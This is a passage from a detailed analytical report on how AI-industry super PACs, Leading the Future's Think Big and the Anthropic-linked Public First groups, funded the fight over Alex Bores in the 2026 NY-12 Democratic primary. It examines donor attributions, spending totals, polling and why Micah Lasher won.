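Leading the Future has one Democratic leader and one Republican leader, and its two affiliates, Think Big and American Mission, each handle one party's races. It funds the affiliates equally. In the second quarter of 2026 it gave each another $10 million, bringing each one's total to $20 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

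By mid-March the network had also spent similar amounts supporting each party, about $2.5 million for Democrats and $2.9 million for Republicans. It had spent another $2.3 million against Bores, nearly as much as it had spent supporting all Democrats combined.

The balance had changed by the end of the midterms. Transformer's tracker credits Think Big with $18.79 million in independent expenditures, and Citation Needed counts $37.6 million for the whole network. If the two trackers cover the same period, the remaining $18.8 million came from the other committees, presumably for Republicans. The totals for the two parties' races are therefore almost identical. But $8.16 million of Think Big's money went to defeating a Democrat, which leaves much less for electing Democrats:

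| Purpose | Mid-March 2026 | End of the midterms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supporting Democrats | about $2.5 million | about $10.6 million |
| Supporting Republicans | about $2.9 million | about $18.8 million |
| Opposing Bores | $2.3 million | $8.16 million |

By this estimate, Republicans received about 64% of the supportive spending. More than half of the gap between the parties comes from the Senate race in South Carolina. Two super PACs in the network spent $4.8 million there on the Republican, Darline Graham, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The table covers only federal races, so it leaves out the $3 million that the parent super PAC gave to American Mission Florida for state elections.

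Leading the Future did support Democrats, and some of that support was unwelcome to Trump. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026) quotes Vlasto on building a coalition of people who believe in "putting the politics and extremes aside". The Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Midterms, The OpenAI Serial Liar Problem* describes how the group and 13 other opponents of the network, worried by the endorsements, urged Democratic members of Congress, including Josh Gottheimer and Yvette Clarke, to disavow the endorsements. In the advertisement that Koltai found, Think Big praised a Utah candidate for fighting Trump's movement.

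Still, a group can spend millions on Democrats without hurting Republicans. Most of the network's money went to primaries and safe seats, where the winner's party was never in doubt. That also counts against the charge that the network was working for Trump, because a group trying to keep Congress Republican would have concentrated on contested seats. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that AI super PACs on both sides of the regulation fight had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. Leading the Future's big exception was the Graham campaign, where it spent heavily to beat a Democrat.

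### Relations with the White House

The network is connected to Trump through its donors, a candidate it supported, and its policy. Its largest donors also gave to groups that support Trump, and he appointed Andreessen to his council of advisers on science and technology. The network supported Byron Donalds, a Florida congressman who had Trump's endorsement for governor. For most of its first year, its policy closely matched the administration's. Fortune reported at the launch that the network would follow the approach of David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser. The network then ran a $10 million campaign for federal law to override state AI laws, which was also the aim of Trump's executive order in December. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (2025), a column by David Weigel about Trump's program, uses the attack on Bores as its opening example.

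The network's support for Donalds is weaker evidence than it looks. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, was pushing for state rules on AI, so a group that opposed such rules had its own reason to care who replaced him. The agreement on state laws is much stronger evidence. The network entered NY-12 over that issue, and it and the administration wanted nearly the same thing, at least until the network began to endorse state laws in 2026. In early June Trump signed an order that let companies voluntarily give the government early access to new models and expressly ruled out using the order to create a licensing requirement. But the RAISE Act, which Leading the Future endorsed at about that time, puts binding duties on developers.

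The White House did not regard Leading the Future as its own. The network had launched without consulting it, and Trump's aides were angry that its money could help Democrats win back seats. In October 2025 a White House official told NBC News that a group run by people close to Chuck Schumer, Vlasto's former boss, would not have the president's blessing. The official warned the group's donors to "think twice about getting on the wrong side of Trump world".

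The Brockmans made both of their gifts the month before the warning, so neither was a response to it. Andreessen Horowitz gave Leading the Future another $25 million in February, after the warning, and Trump still named Andreessen to his council. The donors evidently felt free to ignore the White House on this, and it doesn't seem to have punished them.

Trump's allies then announced their own group. Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026) reported on 30 March that Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, would lead the Innovation Council, and described it as separate from the group that Andreessen and Brockman were funding. Sacks endorsed the Innovation Council. According to Axios, it planned to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose. Leading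 the Future's endorsements of Democrats suggest that it does not require such loyalty to Trump.

The Innovation Council also has much closer ties to MAGA Inc. than Leading the Future does, and can more fairly be described as part of Trump's political operation. Budowich founded MAGA Inc., and its treasurer, Charles Gantt, is an officer of the Innovation Council, according to Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?*.

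By late June, though, it had done very little. Transformer found no record of election spending, and a video the group had posted in April had 15 views. A spokesperson said earlier reports about its spending plans were accurate. As a nonprofit, it can keep some of its activity private for a long time, so the lack of records doesn't prove that it spent nothing. But the $100 million was still just an announced figure, and the White House's displeasure with Leading the Future had not yet produced a serious competitor.

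### Which descriptions the record supports

The filings strongly support the description "funded by Trump donors". The Brockmans, Andreessen and Horowitz have all given to groups that support Trump, and together they supplied nearly all of Leading the Future's money and about 98% of Think Big's.

Small changes in the wording make the claim false:

| Wording | How well it fits |
| --- | --- |
| "Funded by Trump's megadonors" (advertisement supporting Bores) | Accurate for the super PACs. Nobody can say for the nonprofit. |
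| "Run by Trump's megadonors" (Bores's spokesperson) | Wrong about who runs it. Moffatt and Vlasto do, and Vlasto is a Democrat. |
| "Trump's money" | Wrong. Neither Trump nor MAGA Inc. gave any, and the White House warned donors off. |
| "OpenAI's super PAC" | Misleading. Two of its leaders helped to start it, but the filings list no money from the company. |

"Trump money" could mean money from people who also give to Trump, which is accurate, or it could wrongly suggest money from Trump's own operation. Bores usually said "Trump's megadonors", which was less misleading but could still leave voters thinking that Trump had some part in the campaign against Bores. There is no evidence that Trump did.

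Writers who name companies make more mistakes than those who name Trump. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* describes "the AI super PAC funded by OpenAI and Palantir", but neither company is among the PAC's donors. An article on Common Dreams is closer with "Trump-aligned billionaire executives at OpenAI, Palantir, and Andreessen Horowitz", though it gives Palantir the same prominence as the other two on the basis of Joe Lonsdale's $250,000. Lasher, Bores's opponent, made the same kind of error in his victory speech, which Fortune quotes, when he addressed "the two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat, as if OpenAI had paid for the attack on Bores.

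Sledge's description of a super PAC "bankrolled by the president of OpenAI and its investors" avoids all of these problems. It attributes the money to OpenAI's president and investors rather than to the company, and it covers Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI. A Manhattan voter would also have learned more from it about why the donors cared who won than from any phrase with Trump's name in it, because it points to their stake in AI.

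## Anthropic-linked money for Bores and the charge of inconsistency

By the end of the race, super PACs linked to Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, and to one of Anthropic's investors had spent more than twice as much to elect Bores as Think Big had spent to defeat him. His opponents argued that a candidate with such support was in no position to campaign against AI megadonors.

### Where the supporting money came from

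Brad Carson's Public First network, which has the same basic design as Leading the Future, supplied most of the Anthropic-linked money for Bores. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, works alongside one Democratic and one Republican super PAC, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). The Democratic super PAC is Jobs and Democracy PAC.

Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action on 12 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing AI safeguards and that it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines". The press treated the gift as campaign money, as in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). But when Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, a month after the primary, Anthropic (2026) said that both donations were for education and policy work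 and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate", a limit the February announcement had not mentioned.

If the limit applied from the start, Anthropic's own money didn't pay for any advertisement about Bores. It could still have helped him indirectly, because a nonprofit that receives $20 million for its policy work can send more of its other donors' money to super PACs. Carson told Brown and colleagues that his group had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic gave anything. That $30 million would have covered everything Jobs and Democracy PAC later received, so his account and Anthropic's can both be true. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* notes that the law bars federal contractors from giving directly to super PACs, which may explain why Anthropic chose a nonprofit.

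Outsiders can't check any of this, because Public First Action doesn't have to name its donors. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised $20.7 million by the end of September, about 94% of it from entities called Public First or Public First Action. Among the named individuals, Jan Leike of Anthropic gave $100,000 and Todor Markov of Meta gave $50,000.

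Voters could trace Think Big's money to the Brockmans and Andreessen Horowitz. They could trace Jobs and Democracy PAC's money only as far as a nonprofit, and they knew about Anthropic's gift only because the company had announced it. So the super PAC attacking Bores was more open about its donors than the one that did most to help him.

Anthropic's share can be estimated with the same proportional rule that gave $2.7 million for the Brockmans. A week after the primary, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, $20 million of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). It had therefore raised about $60 million shortly before the vote. Anthropic's first gift made up a third of that, the same fraction that the Brockmans gave to Leading the Future. The rule gives about $4.7 million of the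 $15 million that Transformer's tracker credits to Jobs and Democracy PAC for Bores. But if Anthropic's statement about how the group could use its gifts is accurate, the direct share is zero.

Two smaller super PACs named their donors more fully:

- Dream NYC had raised $1.2 million by 3 June. Daniel Ziegler, a machine learning researcher at Anthropic, gave $790,000 of it. Dream NYC's report to the FEC also lists $200,000 from a member of OpenAI's technical staff.
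- You Can Push Back had raised $3.5 million by the end of May, all but $1,500 of it from Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple and an investor in Anthropic. You Can Push Back's report to the FEC lists only $1.9 million in independent expenditures. Another $1 million went on operating costs, including $350,000 for consulting on a field program.

Dream NYC had $104,000 left on 3 June but reported spending about $900,000 more over the next eight days. Voters could not find out before the primary who was paying for that. Petry describes late funding like this as a common way for groups to keep donors hidden until after a vote.

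Some of the support may not have appeared in campaign filings as advertising. *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election* (Nguyen, 2026) summarizes a Politico investigation that found at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts posting in favor of Bores. The evidence suggested that the accounts were connected to You Can Push Back, which declined to comment.

Employees of AI companies also gave directly to Bores's campaign. By early June, Transformer had counted $186,000 from people at Anthropic, $73,800 from Google and $57,500 from OpenAI. These sums are small next to the super PAC spending, but each donor could give only a few thousand dollars. They also show that his support in the industry extended beyond one company.

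### How the two sides compare

Press totals for the race run from $15 million to nearly $30 million, mainly because they count different committees on different dates. They also depend on an unresolved difference over how much the largest committee, Jobs and Democracy PAC, spent for Bores. Teddy Schleifer of the New York Times put the figure at $13.1 million, while Transformer's tracker listed $15.03 million on 1 December. According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, amended filings replace earlier versions, so the tracker shouldn't be counting amended reports twice. Schleifer may have used an earlier set of filings.

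The day before the primary, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), an NPR story carried by Michigan Public, reported a total of more than $15 million for groups linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, and Nguyen both put the total at about $27 million. The Information reported "nearly $30 million".

| Total | What it counts |
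| --- | --- |
| $21.2 million | Jobs and Democracy PAC, at Schleifer's $13.1 million, and Think Big, at $8.1 million |
| More than $15 million (Michigan Public) | "Groups linked to the two companies", apparently before the last filings came in |
| $27 million (Rogelberg) | $19 million from "pro-safety AI super PACs" and $8 million from Leading the Future's side |
| $27.83 million (Nguyen) | $19.4 million from Jobs and Democracy PAC, Dream NYC and You Can Push Back, $8.15 million from Think Big, and about $280,000 that she doesn't itemize |
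| Nearly $30 million (The Information) | "AI-affiliated groups", with no list |

The $19.4 million fits Transformer's figure better than Schleifer's. Jobs and Democracy PAC's $15.03 million, Dream NYC's $1.84 million and the $1.9 million that You Can Push Back had reported by the end of May add up to about $18.8 million. You Can Push Back still had $580,000 in cash then, and spending it on advertising would bring the total to almost exactly $19.4 million. Nguyen's unexplained $280,000 is close to the $250,000 that Guardrails Alliance, the union-backed super PAC, had pledged to spend for Bores. The Information's figure is probably the same total rounded up, perhaps with some operating costs included.

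With Schleifer's lower figure, the three groups supporting Bores spent about $17.4 million, and with Transformer's they spent about $19.4 million. They outspent Think Big by more than two to one in either case. But most of this advantage came very late:

| Date in 2026 | For Bores | Against Bores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 February | about $0.5 million | $1.1 million |
| 4 June | $5.5 million | $4.17 million |
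| 9–10 June | about $7.6 million | $6.47 million |
| 23 June | $19.4 million | $8.15 million |

Jobs and Democracy PAC reported a running total of $3.9 million in its 10 June notice to the FEC, so if Transformer's figure is right, the committee spent nearly three-quarters of its money for Bores in the last two weeks. The two sides had been fairly close until then.

Counting only AI money also gives an incomplete picture of the contest between Bores and Lasher. Michael Bloomberg put $10 million into Stand for New York, a super PAC supporting Lasher, according to City & State's *A cheat sheet to super PACs in the 2026 New York primaries* (2026). Together with Think Big's spending, that makes about $18 million that helped Lasher, compared with $19.4 million for Bores.

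These totals exclude Nuestro PAC, which had spent more than $3 million attacking Lasher by 19 June. One of its donors, Somos PAC, had recently received a large gift from a fund belonging to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. City & State suggests this spending may also have been part of the fight over AI. That is only a guess, since Schmidt's money passed through two committees and Nuestro PAC had other donors.

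### What the supporting advertisements said

Spending reports describe a payment as a "TV buy" or "mailers", so they don't show how much of the $19.4 million was spent on messages about Trump's donors. Petry found that the super PACs had avoided AI up to early June. If they continued to do so, most of the money paid for messages that presented Bores as a good Democrat and had little to do with who was attacking him.

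At least three groups did use the donors in their messaging, though. Public First did so in February and Guardrails Alliance late in the race, and City & State describes a Dream NYC advertisement that was entirely about exposing Think Big's funders.

Dream NYC's advertisement is the most awkward of these. It criticized an AI executive's money while an Anthropic researcher was supplying about two-thirds of the group's own funds. That did not make the charge about Think Big's donors less accurate. But by mentioning only one set of AI donors, the advertisement left voters with the impression that AI money was being spent only against Bores, when by June it was also funding the advertisement.

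The same network also supported Republicans. Transformer reported in February that the first candidates to benefit from the Anthropic-backed operation were Marsha Blackburn, who had helped stop the ban on state AI laws, and Pete Ricketts, who favors export controls. Supporting these candidates is very different from giving $25 million to MAGA Inc., but Bores's supporters couldn't fairly treat Leading the Future's spending on Republicans as disqualifying while ignoring Public First's.

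### Whether AI money bought Bores

Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future turned the criticism over donors back on Bores. He told Brown and colleagues that his group had always predicted that Anthropic and its backers would pay millions to get Bores elected, partly through "dark-money groups". The super PAC said Bores was the only candidate in the race who had been bought. Lasher and Schlossberg made milder versions of the charge in the debates. Other critics pointed to Larsen's money and argued that Bores would be friendly to the cryptocurrency industry too.

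Joshua Achiam, who became OpenAI's chief futurist in February, argued more simply that tech elites had spent more for Bores than against him. The totals support him only if Public First's donors count as tech elites, which the public record can't establish because the source of that money is secret. Larsen, Ziegler, the OpenAI employee, Leike and Markov together gave about $4.7 million, well short of what Think Big spent against Bores. Achiam is probably still right, given Anthropic's gift and the network's ties to the industry.

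Vlasto's claim is much stronger than Achiam's because "bought" implies that the money changed what Bores would do. Bores and his allies gave several answers.

One answer to the charge was that the ban on coordination prevented Bores from controlling the spending. Jobs and Democracy PAC's treasurer had to certify in each spending notice that the group had obeyed the ban. Dream NYC faced questions in February about whether it was working with the campaign, but no public finding shows that it was. The ban means that Bores didn't order these advertisements or approve their wording.

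The rules against coordination didn't require Bores to stay silent about the Anthropic-aligned groups. A candidate may publicly ask a friendly super PAC to stop, but Nguyen reports that his campaign had "assiduously avoided" discussing them. As she noted in May, the rules let him "plausibly distance himself" from whatever the groups did. Even without any coordination, a member of Congress can feel indebted to people who spent $15 million on him.

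The order of events is a better answer. Leading the Future named Bores as a target in November 2025 and had spent $1.1 million against him by the time Public First's Democratic arm put in its first $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Carson's network existed to counter Leading the Future. Larsen said his decision "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates". So Vlasto's prediction came true partly because his group's attack brought in the money.

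Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws, and that without that support none of this would necessarily have happened. That may be true of the wider conflict, but in New York the attack on Bores came before the Anthropic-linked money for him.

But the order of events explains only why the supporting money arrived, not how much there was. Between about 10 June and the primary, the groups supporting Bores spent close to $12 million, while Think Big spent $1.7 million. If they had only wanted to offset Think Big's spending, they would have stopped at roughly the same amount, so by the last two weeks they were trying to win the seat.

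Bores's record is the strongest reply to the charge that he was "bought", and there is no sign that he adopted a position to please a donor. He wrote the RAISE Act and got it through the legislature in June 2025, before either network had spent anything on him. In February 2026 he proposed a federal version that would bring back the independent safety testing in the bill's original text, according to Transformer. He released the plan the same day Anthropic announced its gift to Public First Action, but the testing requirement was older than the gift, and Anthropic would have to meet it too.

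Donors rarely need to change a candidate's mind, however, because they can pick one who already agrees with them. In its July statement, Anthropic called for independent evaluation of powerful models and for governments to be able to block dangerous ones. Bores had been saying something close to that for months. His record can't show how he would vote when Anthropic's business interests conflict with AI safety.

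Bores's allies also argued that money for regulation is different from money against it. Carson objected to the idea of "two billionaires fighting it out" and described two philosophical movements, both with wealthy supporters. The donor lists give him some support, since an OpenAI employee was Dream NYC's second-largest donor and people at Google, Meta and Microsoft gave to Bores's campaign. Those donations are hard to explain if the race was only a fight between two companies.

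Anthropic says it doesn't support these policies for its own benefit, since good rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like it. A company that pays to promote rules it would have to follow has a better claim to be acting on principle than one that pays to avoid them. But the rules might still help Anthropic against competitors that find them harder to meet. Molly White, a researcher who tracks the industry's political spending, told NPR that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition" between the two companies, both of which were planning to go public.

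How inconsistent Bores was depends on which argument he was making about donors. Larsen's $3.5 million made it very hard for him to argue that billionaires shouldn't buy elections. He could still complain that Trump's donors were against him, because the people known to have funded his side weren't major Trump donors, though nobody can say the same of everyone behind Public First. His best argument was that Leading the Future wanted to punish a legislator for regulating AI, and support from Anthropic's side doesn't make that false.

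Writers on both sides have also confused companies with the groups linked to them. Fortune ran the Associated Press story under a headline crediting Anthropic with spending $10 million to rescue Bores, although the story itself describes groups "partly funded by Anthropic". Petry makes a similar mistake about OpenAI when he calls Think Big "a super PAC funded by OpenAI".

### Objections to the spending on both sides

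John O'Farrell objected to the spending by both sides. He was the first outside general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, left in May 2025 and still has money in its funds. In *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy*, published in The New York Times two weeks before the primary, O'Farrell (2026) accused Leading the Future of trying to intimidate politicians. He said he understood why Public First Action had responded but didn't support that either, because "huge political spending is toxic to our democracy".

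O'Farrell also warned that candidates who accept the industry's money risk appearing beholden to it. Vlasto said roughly the same about Bores, but O'Farrell has no wish to help Leading the Future. The practical difficulty with his position is that if Public First had stayed out, Think Big's $8 million would have gone largely unanswered, and other legislators might have drawn the lesson he feared. He would presumably answer that public exposure works better than matching the money, and he disclosed that he might pay for some of that exposure himself.

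Adrien Ecoffet, an AI researcher, complained about the waste. O'Farrell listed better uses for the industry's money, including AI training for politicians and regulators, trials in public services, and research institutes on job losses. The complaint applies most to the groups supporting Bores. Carson was comfortable with Lasher on AI, so his network spent most of its $15 million in two weeks on a choice between two candidates it could accept. Kovacevich says Public First wanted to be able to claim it had elected a champion of AI regulation, and to show other politicians that it would stand by them. If so, it was spending to build a reputation as well as to win a seat, as Leading the Future was.

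Guardrails Alliance presented itself as an alternative to the billionaires, and its co-founder Shaunna Thomas said it wasn't trying to fight Leading the Future with "another set of billionaires". But the group was an ally of Bores with different donors rather than a critic of both sides. It bought advertisements for him, and Thomas directed her criticism at the part of the industry that opposes regulation.

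Lasher was freer to criticize both, since neither network had spent money to support him and Bloomberg had put $10 million into supporting him. In his victory speech, he told the two companies that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment.

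## What the theme did in the race

Lasher beat Bores by 4,303 votes, 41,940 to 37,637. Bores finished second in a crowded field after months of telling voters that Trump's megadonors were afraid of him. Nobody has published a direct measurement of how much that message helped him. The best evidence comes from polls that asked about other things and from experiments in other elections.

### The result

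Lasher won with 38.9% of the vote to Bores's 34.9%. Jack Schlossberg came third with 10.9%, followed by the public health expert Nina Schwalbe with 7.2% and George Conway with 6.1%. A total of 107,890 people voted. The winner needed only a plurality, and more than a quarter of voters chose someone other than Lasher or Bores.

Lasher won the Upper West Side comfortably, as most people expected. More surprisingly, he also won many precincts that had looked like Bores's on the Upper East Side, which Bores represented in the Assembly. Bores did best in the younger parts of the district and carried Midtown, Kips Bay and Hudson Yards.

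### Bores's standing in the polls

Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode AI, told Axios after the vote that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. He said the backlash "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat".

There are no published polls from before the super PAC named Bores as a target in November 2025, so this claim has no baseline. The earliest poll, by Schoen Cooperman Research, is from 4–9 February 2026. It did put Bores in single digits, at 9%, but Think Big had been advertising against him since December. If the poll was right, the attacks had not yet lifted him much.

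It may not have been right, because polls taken a few weeks later differed widely. Public Policy Polling's *New York CD 12 Survey Results* (2026) had Bores in first place with 20%. In the same week, GQR's *Conway Competitive in U.S. House Democratic Primary* (2026) had him at 11%, as did a second Schoen Cooperman poll. Hart Research's *NY 12 CD Primary Survey* (2026) had him at 19% in March. Honan Strategy Group, Tavern Research and Emerson College Polling published surveys later in the spring.

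| Dates in 2026 | Pollster (sponsor, where known) | Sample | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4–9 February | Schoen Cooperman | 300 | 9% | 8% | 23% | 16% | 33% |
| 22–25 February | Schoen Cooperman (Leading the Future) | 300 | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% | 36% |
| 26–27 February | Public Policy Polling (Public First Action) | 608 | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% | 30% |
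| 25 February–2 March | GQR (Conway's campaign) | 500 | 11% | 11% | 25% | 16% | 33% |
| 9–13 March | Hart Research | 404 | 19% | 14% | 22% | 10% | 28% |
| 16–22 April | Honan | 300 | 19% | 28% | 20% | 9% | 23% |
| 6–9 May | Hart Research | 400 | 21% | 20% | 17% | 10% | 28% |
| 11–15 May | Tavern | 910 | 20% | 16% | 17% | 9% | 28% |
| 12–14 May | GQR | 500 | 26% | 23% | 14% | 17% | not given |
| 16–17 May | Emerson College Polling | 425 | 20% | 22% | 11% | 10% | 32% |
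| 23 June | Result | 107,890 | 34.9% | 38.9% | 10.9% | 6.1% | |

The polls' sponsors explain some of the disagreement between them. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported figures that each super PAC network supplied, and these match the late February polls by Public Policy Polling and Schoen Cooperman. Public First Action wanted Bores to look like a leader, Leading the Future wanted him to look weak, and Conway wanted to look competitive. All three released polls that suited them. A sponsor can do this without faking anything, by keeping its less helpful polls private.

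Question wording may have mattered too. Public Policy Polling asked whom people would vote for if the primary "was today" and offered only the four best-known candidates, with Bores listed first. Its published results don't show whether it changed the order between interviews. Hart Research also included Schwalbe as a choice and pressed undecided voters to say which way they leaned.

Brad Carson of Public First told Transformer that Leading the Future had spent nearly $2 million on a smear against Bores "and the result is that he's leading the primary". Carson's own poll had Bores one point ahead of Lasher, which is effectively a tie, and it could not show why Bores was in that position.

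Comparing polls by the same firm is safer. Hart Research had Bores at 19% in March and 21% in May, while Lasher went from 14% to 20%. GQR's polls show a much larger rise for Bores, from 11% to 26%, but its May figures include no undecided voters, which would raise every candidate's share. Lasher's share also more than doubled in those polls. So Bores's support looks fairly flat through the spring, while Lasher was catching up.

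The balance between Bores and Lasher changed even less in the last weeks. Bores had 47.6% of their combined support in Emerson's May poll and 47.3% of their combined vote on primary day. The AI groups on both sides spent about two-thirds of their money after 4 June, apparently without changing that balance. But Emerson's sample was too small to rule out a shift of several points, and the two sides' advertising may have cancelled out.

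Calvin's account also leaves out a comparison with Lasher, another little-known assemblymember, who had 6% or 8% in Schoen Cooperman's February polls and finished with 39%. No AI super PAC attacked him, so a candidate could evidently rise that far in this race without a backlash.

### How voters reacted to what they heard

Public Policy Polling asked how much people had seen, heard or read about Bores lately, and 80% said at least a little. Asked what kind of information it was, 56% said mostly negative and 9% said mostly positive. Two weeks later, Hart Research asked a narrower question about communications in "the past few weeks", and 41% said they had come across something about him. About half of those people called it mostly negative.

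The attacks were therefore getting through. Voters' reaction to them seems to have depended heavily on age:

| Public Policy Polling, February 2026 | 18 to 45 | 46 to 65 | Over 65 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had heard "a lot" about Bores | 36% | 22% | 25% |
| Said it was mostly negative | 58% | 52% | 58% |
| Favorable view of Bores | 40% | 23% | 15% |
| Unfavorable view of Bores | 10% | 18% | 26% |
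| Would vote for Bores | 31% | 22% | 10% |

The youngest and oldest voters were equally likely to say that what they had heard about Bores was mostly bad, but the youngest liked him by four to one and the oldest disliked him. Perhaps younger voters discounted the advertisements because they knew or guessed who was behind them. They may equally have already liked a 35-year-old computer scientist, or got their news about him elsewhere. The poll results don't show which explanation is right.

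Bores's weakness among older voters does help to explain his defeat, since 40% of Public Policy Polling's likely voters were over 65. A poll of 416 likely voters by AARP, the advocacy group for older Americans, rotated the order of the candidates and found Lasher ahead by 32% to 21% among voters aged 50 and over. Bores also did much worse with women than with men in February, 13% against 29%. His campaign later instructed that women over 55 should hear how he had "stood up to powerful interests", which suggests that it knew about both problems.

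Bores had worse ratings than Lasher, which is consistent with an effective attack. In Hart Research's March poll, 37% of voters had a positive view of each man, but 17% had a negative view of Bores and only 6% of Lasher. Among voters who rated them, 86% liked Lasher and 69% liked Bores. Lasher was less well known, so he had more room to gain support as voters learned who he was.

The same poll contains the best published figure supporting the theory that the attention helped Bores. Among voters familiar with all four major candidates, he led Lasher 38% to 24%. But no more than 43% of the sample could rate Lasher, so this group had at most about 170 people. They were also the voters who followed the race most closely, and they may have preferred Bores for his record.

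Nguyen (2026), in *AI tried to bury this politician*, reports that the campaign's internal polling similarly found that people who had been told bad things about Bores were more likely to support him. Her article gives no sample size or question wording. The finding has the same weakness as the Hart figure, because nobody randomly assigned voters to receive the attacks. Campaigns send mail to likely voters, and people who notice political advertising tend to be more interested in politics.

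Neither Public Policy Polling's questionnaire nor Hart Research's March one mentions Leading the Future, Greg Brockman or Trump's donors, so the polls show at most what voters thought of the attacks. A pollster could have tested Bores's theme directly by telling half of a sample who was paying for the advertisements and comparing their answers with the other half's.

### Publicity and fundraising

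There is a stronger case that Leading the Future made Bores famous than that it won him votes. Lis Smith, a Democratic strategist who ran Pete Buttigieg's presidential campaign, told Nguyen that Bores "wasn't exactly a well-known quantity" before the AI companies' backers targeted him. She called the exposure "a gift" in the most expensive media market in the country. The New Yorker, The New York Times and Politico all covered the fight over him, and New York magazine ran a cover feature on the race.

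The timing of the campaign's own advertising supports her. Bores bought his first advertisements on 11 May, almost seven months after he entered the race, when he was already tied for the lead. Something else had made him known, though that could include the pro-Bores super PACs, which had been spending since February. His spokesperson, Alyssa Cass, said the campaign had expected to work hard to get voters to care about AI regulation, but that from December its opponents "started doing that work for us".

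Nguyen calls Leading the Future's advertising a kind of free campaign for Bores, which probably overstates how much it helped him. An advertisement tying a Democrat to deportations makes his name better known but also gives voters a reason to dislike him, and Bores's negative ratings were almost three times Lasher's in the March poll. Some of the coverage also hurt him, including Bloomberg's reporting on why he left Palantir.

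Fundraising is weaker evidence. By 3 June Bores had raised $3.65 million, about $1 million more than Lasher. But Schlossberg had raised $3.92 million and Conway $6.65 million without a super PAC threatening either of them, and both finished far behind. A third of Bores's total had come in on his first day, before the super PAC named him.

### Other reasons Lasher could have won

Nadler endorsed Lasher on 9 February, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)* (2026). Lasher had worked for Nadler, Hochul and Bloomberg, and all three backed him. Strauss (2026), in *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*, adds that much of the West Side political establishment did too. Two candidates who dropped out, Liam Elkind and Erik Bottcher, also endorsed him. Nadler had won with the same base in 2022, when redistricting set him against the East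 Side congresswoman Carolyn Maloney. Maloney, the teachers' union and several other large unions backed Bores, but the West Side's candidate won again.

Establishment support did not guarantee a win that night. In the 10th and 13th districts, which also include parts of Manhattan, primary voters rejected incumbents in favor of more left-wing candidates. But NY-12 had no comparable left-wing contender among its leading candidates, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani stayed out of the race.

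Religion and Israel may have played some part in the race. Lasher is Jewish, and after winning he said he was proud to represent the most Jewish congressional district in the country and thanked the rabbis and community leaders who had helped him. But Strauss describes both Lasher and Bores as pro-Israel and critical of Benjamin Netanyahu, so voters had little reason to choose between them on Israel policy.

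Voters had little reason to choose between Bores and Lasher on AI either. Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. A voter who was worried about AI and believed everything Bores said about the donors could choose Lasher and expect much the same votes in Congress. Because both leading candidates were on the same side of the issue, the result couldn't really show how much it mattered to voters, though NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI* (2026) had suggested before the vote that it might.

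AI may not have mattered much to most voters. Rogelberg cites a national Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. Appealing to hostility toward Trump was much more reliable in Manhattan, since 89% of Public Policy Polling's respondents disapproved of him, but every candidate was doing it. Schlossberg and Conway competed with Bores for voters who wanted a fighter, and their combined vote was more than four times the margin between Bores and Lasher.

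The Palantir attack ads could have lost Bores a few thousand votes among older Democrats who cared about immigration. The $19.4 million that AI-linked groups spent supporting him could have won him more votes than that or made Lasher's complaint about "half the story" more convincing, and it probably did some of each.

No one can separate these influences using a single election, because they came together and partly caused one another. Leading the Future's attack gave Bores his theme, brought in much of the money that supported him, and led reporters to write about him. Without the attack, the money and coverage would have changed along with the theme. There was also no similar district in which a super PAC attacked a similar candidate who kept quiet about its donors. Because the margin was four points, almost any of these factors could have decided the race without having a very large effect.

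### Experiments on naming an advertisement's donors

Political scientists can separate these things by showing people the same advertisement and varying only what they learn about its sponsor. Two American studies from the years after *Citizens United* are the usual starting point.

In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky showed participants an outside group's attack ad and gave some of them information about the group's donors. Those given the information were more supportive of the candidate under attack. Dowling and Wichowsky concluded that voters may discount a group's message once they know about the financial interests behind it. They also found some evidence that the effect depends on how the information is presented.

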